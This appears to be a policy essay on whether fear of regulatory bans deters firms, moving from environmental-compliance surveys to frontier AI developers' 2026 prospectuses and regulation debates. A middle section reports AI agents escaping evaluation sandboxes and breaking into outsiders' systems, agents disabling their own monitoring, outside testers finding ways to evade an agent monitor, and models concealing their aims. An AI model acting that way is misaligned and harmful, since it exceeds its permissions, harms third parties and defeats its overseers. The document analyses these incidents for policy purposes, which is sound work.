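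Of these managers, 89 percent remembered a fine against some other company, but only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry. About 63 percent said their firm had acted after hearing of a penalty elsewhere. The most common response was to review existing programmes, which 57 percent reported, while 32 percent said their firm had installed new equipment.

The managers do not seem to have calculated the risk as the economic models assume. Those who thought detection and a fine more probable were no more likely to report taking action. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case put it at about a tenth of the actual amount. Thornton and colleagues think the penalties mainly reminded law-abiding firms to check their own conduct and reassured them that competitors who cheated would get caught.

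Reputation may matter more to firms than fines do. A firm with a bad reputation can lose customers, anger its neighbours and attract more inspectors. In longer interviews, some environmental managers said they feared losing their jobs more than a legal penalty. But when managers described cases at other firms, they were far more likely to mention fines and prison than bad publicity. Concern for its own reputation gives a firm a reason to avoid causing a catastrophe, which is a different motive from fear of an industry-wide ban.

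One survey question, about the chance that environmental penalties would lead to a plant closing, came close to asking about a ban. Half the managers who answered saw no chance of closure, and 85 percent put the chance at 10 percent or less. Those who thought closure more likely were also more likely to report that their firm had acted, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the electroplating firms were excluded. The prospect of closure may make managers careful, but few of these managers expected it.

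These penalties punished firms for breaking rules already in force. For rules still to come, the best test is a survey experiment about AI. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2020), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers online, all from healthcare, transport or retail businesses with at least 50 employees. They randomly assigned the managers to five groups. One group read about the commercial promise of AI and the issues a company should consider, and the other four read about AI and the law instead. The managers then reported how many of ten business processes they planned to use AI in, and how important they thought various ethical issues were. On average, they planned to use AI in 3.4 processes.

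| What managers read about | Change in processes planned for AI | Rise in stated concern for safety (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI bill in Congress | −0.55 | 0.24 |
| Their own industry's regulator | −0.39 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Existing law, such as negligence | −0.62 | 0.25 |
| Data privacy rules | −0.44 | 0.19 |

Reading about the general bill cut managers' planned use of AI by about 16 percent of the average. Their concern for safety rose modestly, by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a typical manager from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. They also planned to spend 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy and about 2 points less on training staff, though the evidence for the cut in training was weaker. The drop in planned use was clear only at firms with less than $10 million in revenue. The published version of the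 study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports the same trade-off between concern and adoption.

The managers' plans, at least, look like anticipatory adjustment. But they planned to use less AI, which is not the same as using it more safely. Cutting back is also easier for a shop or a hospital that buys AI than for a company that sells it. Some of the rise in concern may come from the questionnaire, which asked about safety just after a passage on legal duties. Managers read that they should expect the bill in 2020, but Congress never passed it, and the survey did not record whether they later used less AI.

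### Students, managers and boards

The neglect of rare losses is probably the laboratory finding that applies best to boards. Directors have much more at stake than a student who might lose 64 cents, and they can pay engineers and insurers to estimate the odds. But having more at stake does not give them experience of a disaster that has never happened, and if the engineers have never seen one either, their estimate may suffer from the same lack of experience. Hertwig and colleagues also counted any outcome with a probability of up to 20 percent as rare, and most industrial catastrophes are far less likely than that.

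The group games are harder to apply to firms, because some differences suggest that firms would do less than the students to prevent a catastrophe, and others that they would do more. When the target was uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted that selfish players would buy nothing, but the students bought about half of what they had pledged. Directors who owe a duty to shareholders may be less generous. The students also bore the losses they caused, whereas an executive who approves a risky project may have retired before it goes wrong. On the other hand, firms in an industry deal with one another for decades and can sign contracts, which the students could not.

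The surveys probably make firms look more careful than they are. A compliance officer may not know why the directors refused a precaution, or may know and not want to tell a stranger on the telephone. Union Carbide's staff, for example, are unlikely to have told a researcher why the planners dropped the 50 ppm limit on vinyl chloride. The managers also answered questions about inspections and software, and none of them had to decide whether to give up a profitable project because an accident might close the whole industry. A board facing that choice would have to estimate what a ban would cost, and the people proposing the project would usually supply the figures.

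## What frontier AI developers say and do

American law requires a company to tell investors what could go wrong before it sells them shares. Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, one of the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its October 2026 prospectus warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public anger and "sweeping regulatory responses", and that these could hurt its business even if its own models had done no harm (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic wrote the warning before any such disaster, so it does not reflect hindsight.

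### The prospectuses

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic doubted that any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also told investors that its models write a large share of its code, do some of its safety research, and have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their aims. Boeing's managers and the bankers of 2006 do not seem to have put similar warnings in writing.

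Risk sections are long partly because they protect the company. Shareholders who lose money can sue if managers knew about a danger and left it out, so lawyers list nearly everything. Anthropic's risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

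Candour could also hurt the company. The State of AI, an industry news site, argued before the filing came out that if Anthropic described the danger as its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers and hostile senators could use the admission against it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a newsletter writer on AI, argues that the company played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as routine. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing tells readers little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. The passage on regulation is good evidence that Anthropic foresees a backlash, but it is no evidence that anyone there has given up a product because of one.

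Anthropic also feared a different backlash. It told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over staff visas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It had grounds for this, since in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeal court upheld the label in September.

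In June the Commerce Department had also used export controls against Anthropic, forcing two of its models offline. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that this kind of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. He expected the company and the government to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. Executives can see from this that Washington is willing to act against AI companies without waiting for a disaster, but they cannot easily tell which precautions would keep them out of trouble, since some of Anthropic's trouble came from being cautious.

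SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its 2026 prospectus, presented AI regulation as an ordinary business risk. It warned that new laws could "delay or halt deployment of new systems" and force the company to change features such as the "Unhinged" mode of its chatbot, Grok. Regulators were already investigating claims that people had used its AI to make sexualised images. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) describes similar concerns in the first version. SpaceX's discussion of AI rules covers laws that legislators have passed or are considering, but not the possibility that a rival's accident might lead to harsher ones. Its managers may not expect that, or its lawyers may have thought it too remote to list for a company that also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

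OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. American rules let a company keep its draft filing private until shortly before it starts marketing the shares, so OpenAI's list of risks was not public at the time.

### What the Amodeis said in June

In a Bloomberg documentary in June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI could be banned, most likely because something had gone badly wrong. In that case, he added, "maybe it deserves to be", as NDTV reported. His sister Daniela, the company's president, gave a similar warning that month. According to Bloomberg Originals' *Daniela Amodei Warns AI Could Face Public Bans If the Industry Missteps* (2026), she said the industry was trying to learn from the social media companies' mistakes and regulate itself early.

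Daniela Amodei was describing pre-emptive self-regulation, which social media companies mostly practised when a specific penalty was close. Dario Amodei's answer fits the deterrence claim less well. He foresaw a ban but seemed to think it might be justified. At about the same time, he published an essay calling for independent tests for cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of human control, and for governments to have the power to block the release of models that failed. Like Charles Prince of Citigroup and the unnamed executive in Russell's story, he appears to see regulation partly as a rescue.

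Both Amodeis also had shares to sell in Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to go public. People who call their own product dangerous invite suspicion, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had left test environments and broken into other systems. These incidents were minor warning shots.

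Anthropic's cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer has a model attack computer systems to test its abilities. Four Anthropic models gained access to real systems belonging to outsiders. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is only partly reassuring, because it means that a model can break into a stranger's computer just by carrying out its task. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) links to a report that three organisations were affected. The article also says that, according to Philadelphia police officials, an Anthropic model sent them a false tip in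 a homicide investigation in July.

OpenAI said that some of its agents had also disabled their own monitoring. It paused training for two weeks and then resumed.

In a rare outside check of OpenAI's safeguards, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

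These companies behaved better than the vinyl chloride producers. They disclosed the break-ins, and OpenAI let outsiders look for vulnerabilities and publish what they found. But the gap in monitoring was basic, and a company that seriously feared a ban would presumably have closed it before inviting them in. A two-week pause is also short, and it costs far less than losing the business.

There is little public evidence that fear of regulation motivated any of this. The closest is Anthropic's warning to investors that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, the result could be more safety incidents and "regulatory intervention". That warning is general and does not explain any particular decision. Other motives would have been enough. Breaking into someone else's computers is usually a crime, the victims might have found out, corporate customers do not want software that does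 this, and some of the staff think the technology could end in catastrophe. Union Carbide's reasons became clear only when a lawsuit opened its files, and the same may be true here.

Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies over the break-ins as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI law exempts research and so does not cover the tests. The regulatory response is roughly what Bucky, a commenter who replied to lc, expected of a small AI disaster. Managers watching it would learn that if their agents break into other people's systems, the company will face questions and possibly a fine.

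### Calls to slow down, and the charge of capture

Also in June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that Anthropic's peers worldwide agreed and the agreement could be enforced. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

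In November Amodei called for a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Anthropic's draft bill would also limit when the government may block a model. The company has an obvious interest in such limits after what happened in June, but they could also improve deterrence. The "safe harbor" agreements for woodpeckers rested on the same idea, that owners have less reason to rush if they know what the government will leave alone.

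David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that established companies shape rules to suit themselves, often by keeping out competitors. The charge has some historical support. The airlines that wanted federal licences in the 1920s already employed inspectors, unlike the barnstormers. Anthropic already tests its models at length, so compulsory tests would probably cost it less than they would cost a newcomer.

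Newcomer and Dotan (2026), two journalists who cover start-ups, responded to such suspicions in June by arguing that Anthropic's message is good marketing because it is sincere. But a sincere company can still profit from a rule, so their argument doesn't fully answer the suspicions. A better reply is that the 60-to-90-day wait would fall on the leading developers. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company trying to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to start by delaying that plan. Lawmakers can also spare small firms, as California did in its 2025 frontier AI law by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

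Other parts of the industry have worked to prevent rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to spend on electing opponents of strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but in 2025 he told it that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A firm that feared a ban might do all this, as the economic models predict, but so might a firm that only wanted to avoid paperwork.

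In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress has passed neither, but the drafts could still matter after an AI disaster. Germany was able to close its reactors so quickly after Fukushima partly because it returned to a plan it had made nine years earlier, and American lawmakers would similarly already have a text to vote on.

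### The five links applied to AI

The developers see that their work could cause a catastrophe. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and no chemical or nuclear executive seems to have offered such a figure about his own industry. But Amodei's estimate is about AI in general. A manager deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate for that model, and most managers probably think their own company is one of the careful ones. If every developer expects the disaster to come from somebody else, general alarm may have little effect on decisions about any particular product. In the race model described earlier, alarm even makes a firm hurry if it thinks it is safer than its rivals.

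Whether they expect harsh rules is less clear. The Amodeis do, while SpaceX wrote mainly about ordinary ones. An AI disaster would probably have a visible culprit, though hackers or a careless customer might share the blame. There would also be organised opposition to AI. NDTV cites a Reuters poll in which more than half of Americans feared that AI could put them or a relative out of work, and Anthropic listed local opposition to data centres among its risks. However, AI has no ready substitute. Germany could replace nuclear power with coal, but a country whose offices, hospitals and armed forces had come to depend on AI would be closer to Louisiana, which still depended on oil after the spill. A ban becomes harder the longer developers go without a disaster, because that dependence has more time to grow.

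Foreign competition gives American developers another reason to think a national ban unlikely or brief. An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and opponents would quickly point this out to any lawmaker who proposed one. Amodei doubts that companies around the world could agree to slow down.

The loss from a ban would be very large. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June and, according to the Associated Press, at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. Suppose a permanent ban would destroy the whole $1.75 trillion, and a precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the managers put the chance of a permanent ban after a catastrophe at 5 percent, the precaution is worth about $440 million to the company.

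Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than the quarter before. If the precaution delayed a new model, and with it all the company's growth, by one month, the company would lose about 12 percent of its revenue at that growth rate, or $2 billion in a single quarter. The precaution would pay for itself only if managers put the chance of a permanent ban at about 23 percent or higher, or 11 percent if only half the lost revenue would have been profit. These sums ignore the company's other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but they show that large expected profits do not by themselves make a firm patient, because faster growth raises the losses from waiting as well as from a ban.

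Anthropic's computing contracts add to the pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mills notes that some of them require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere. Anthropic therefore has strong reason to fear a ban, because it would still owe these payments but have no income. A long voluntary delay would hurt it in the same way.

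Developers have shown care by accepting outside testers, disclosing break-ins and asking for rules, but they have also lobbied against rules and carried on after brief pauses. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will host resident evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If every developer takes that position on slowing down, none will do it, though each might prefer that all did.

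As the economic models showed, fear of a ban gives no protection against a catastrophe after which nobody could impose one. AI developers describe such outcomes. Ortutay recalls Amodei's warning in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Closing a company's offices would not stop copies of a model running on thousands of strangers' machines. If the agents had also disrupted communications and payments, officials would have more urgent work than drafting a law.

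### Why the threat might work better in AI

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so each would bear a large share of the loss from an industry-wide ban and can watch what the others do. Nuclear utilities managed to police one another even though there were several dozen of them. AI developers also have more at stake than most firms in the historical cases. Vinyl chloride was one product among many for Union Carbide, while Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI.

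Frontier AI developers are also less judgment-proof than they were. In 2025 Trout doubted that many AI start-ups could survive a $20 billion bill. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, enough to pay such a bill six times but not enough to pay one for $10 trillion.

Some executives could also act on their fears without losing their jobs. Russell believed that investors would remove a chief executive who stopped. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), an entity belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. The company's legal form also requires it to balance its shareholders' profits against the public's interests. Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily force Anthropic to hurry, though Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks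 like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The forecast of a backlash is also common knowledge. AI executives discuss it on television and a senator has written the bill, whereas oil companies and banks mostly had to imagine a backlash, if they thought of one at all. If fear of a ban can ever restrain an industry before a disaster, it should restrain AI developers.

These are good reasons to think the fear is real, but weaker reasons to think it changes much of what developers do. Founders who can't be fired can still lose to a competitor, and a few firms can compete as hard as many. The developers that a ban would hurt most are also the closest to winning that competition.

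### Remedies that do not wait for a disaster

Lawmakers have other ways to put pressure on developers, and these depend less on what managers expect a frightened government to do.

| Measure | Works on managers who expect no backlash? | Works when the harm exceeds what the firm owns? | Binds careless rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a ban | No | Only while a government can still impose one | No |
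| Trigger fixed in law | Yes | Yes, if a smaller incident comes first | Yes, at home |
| Liability | Yes | No | Only those with money to lose |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Only through the insurer's inspections | Yes, at home |
| Outside evaluation with power to block | Yes | Yes, if the tests catch the danger | Yes, at home |

SpaceX's rocket business already faces a fixed trigger, because the Federal Aviation Administration can order an investigation and hold up further launches after a mishap. SpaceX told investors that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, had led to such investigations and delays, and that the rocket could fly again only once the agency was satisfied that the fault did not endanger the public. The agency can act without a vote in Congress, and the halt applies to the company that had the mishap. A similar AI law might stop work on any model whose agents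 break into an outside system until an independent body has checked the repair. Under such a law, the length of OpenAI's pause would have depended on that body.

A trigger that everyone knows in advance also removes much of the uncertainty that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But it rewards firms for hiding incidents. California requires large developers to report serious ones, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Triggers can also go out of date. Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less.

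Vinyl chloride producers stopped selling to aerosol makers because they feared lawsuits, while fear of regulation did not get them to clean up their factories, so liability has a better record than one might guess. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue the largest AI developers if they failed to take reasonable care and caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic thought after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the governor vetoed it. Liability works best for medium-sized disasters, which a rich company could pay for. It works poorly when a court cannot tell whether the developer, a hacker or a customer was to blame.

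Anthropic's doubts about insurers are a reason not to rely on compulsory insurance for the largest catastrophes. They are a weaker objection to Trout's version, in which a specialised insurer would set safety standards for all the leading developers. The conditions that the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer attached to its cover probably mattered more than the size of its payouts. Even a $20 billion policy is small relative to a company worth $1.75 trillion, so an AI insurer would have to rely on the right to inspect developers and to refuse the cover they would legally need to operate.

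Outside evaluation has the best recent evidence behind it, because two researchers took only three weeks to find that OpenAI was leaving whole training runs unmonitored. Most such evaluations now happen at a company's invitation. Amodei's proposal would make them compulsory and let officials act on the results. The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale since August 2026.

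The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. The FAA had the power to refuse the aircraft a certificate, but it relied on what Boeing told it about MCAS. AI evaluators face a further difficulty. Anthropic says its models have become better at concealing their behaviour and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Testers who see only the finished model could miss a great deal. They would need access to the company's internal systems and enough time to attack them, as METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.
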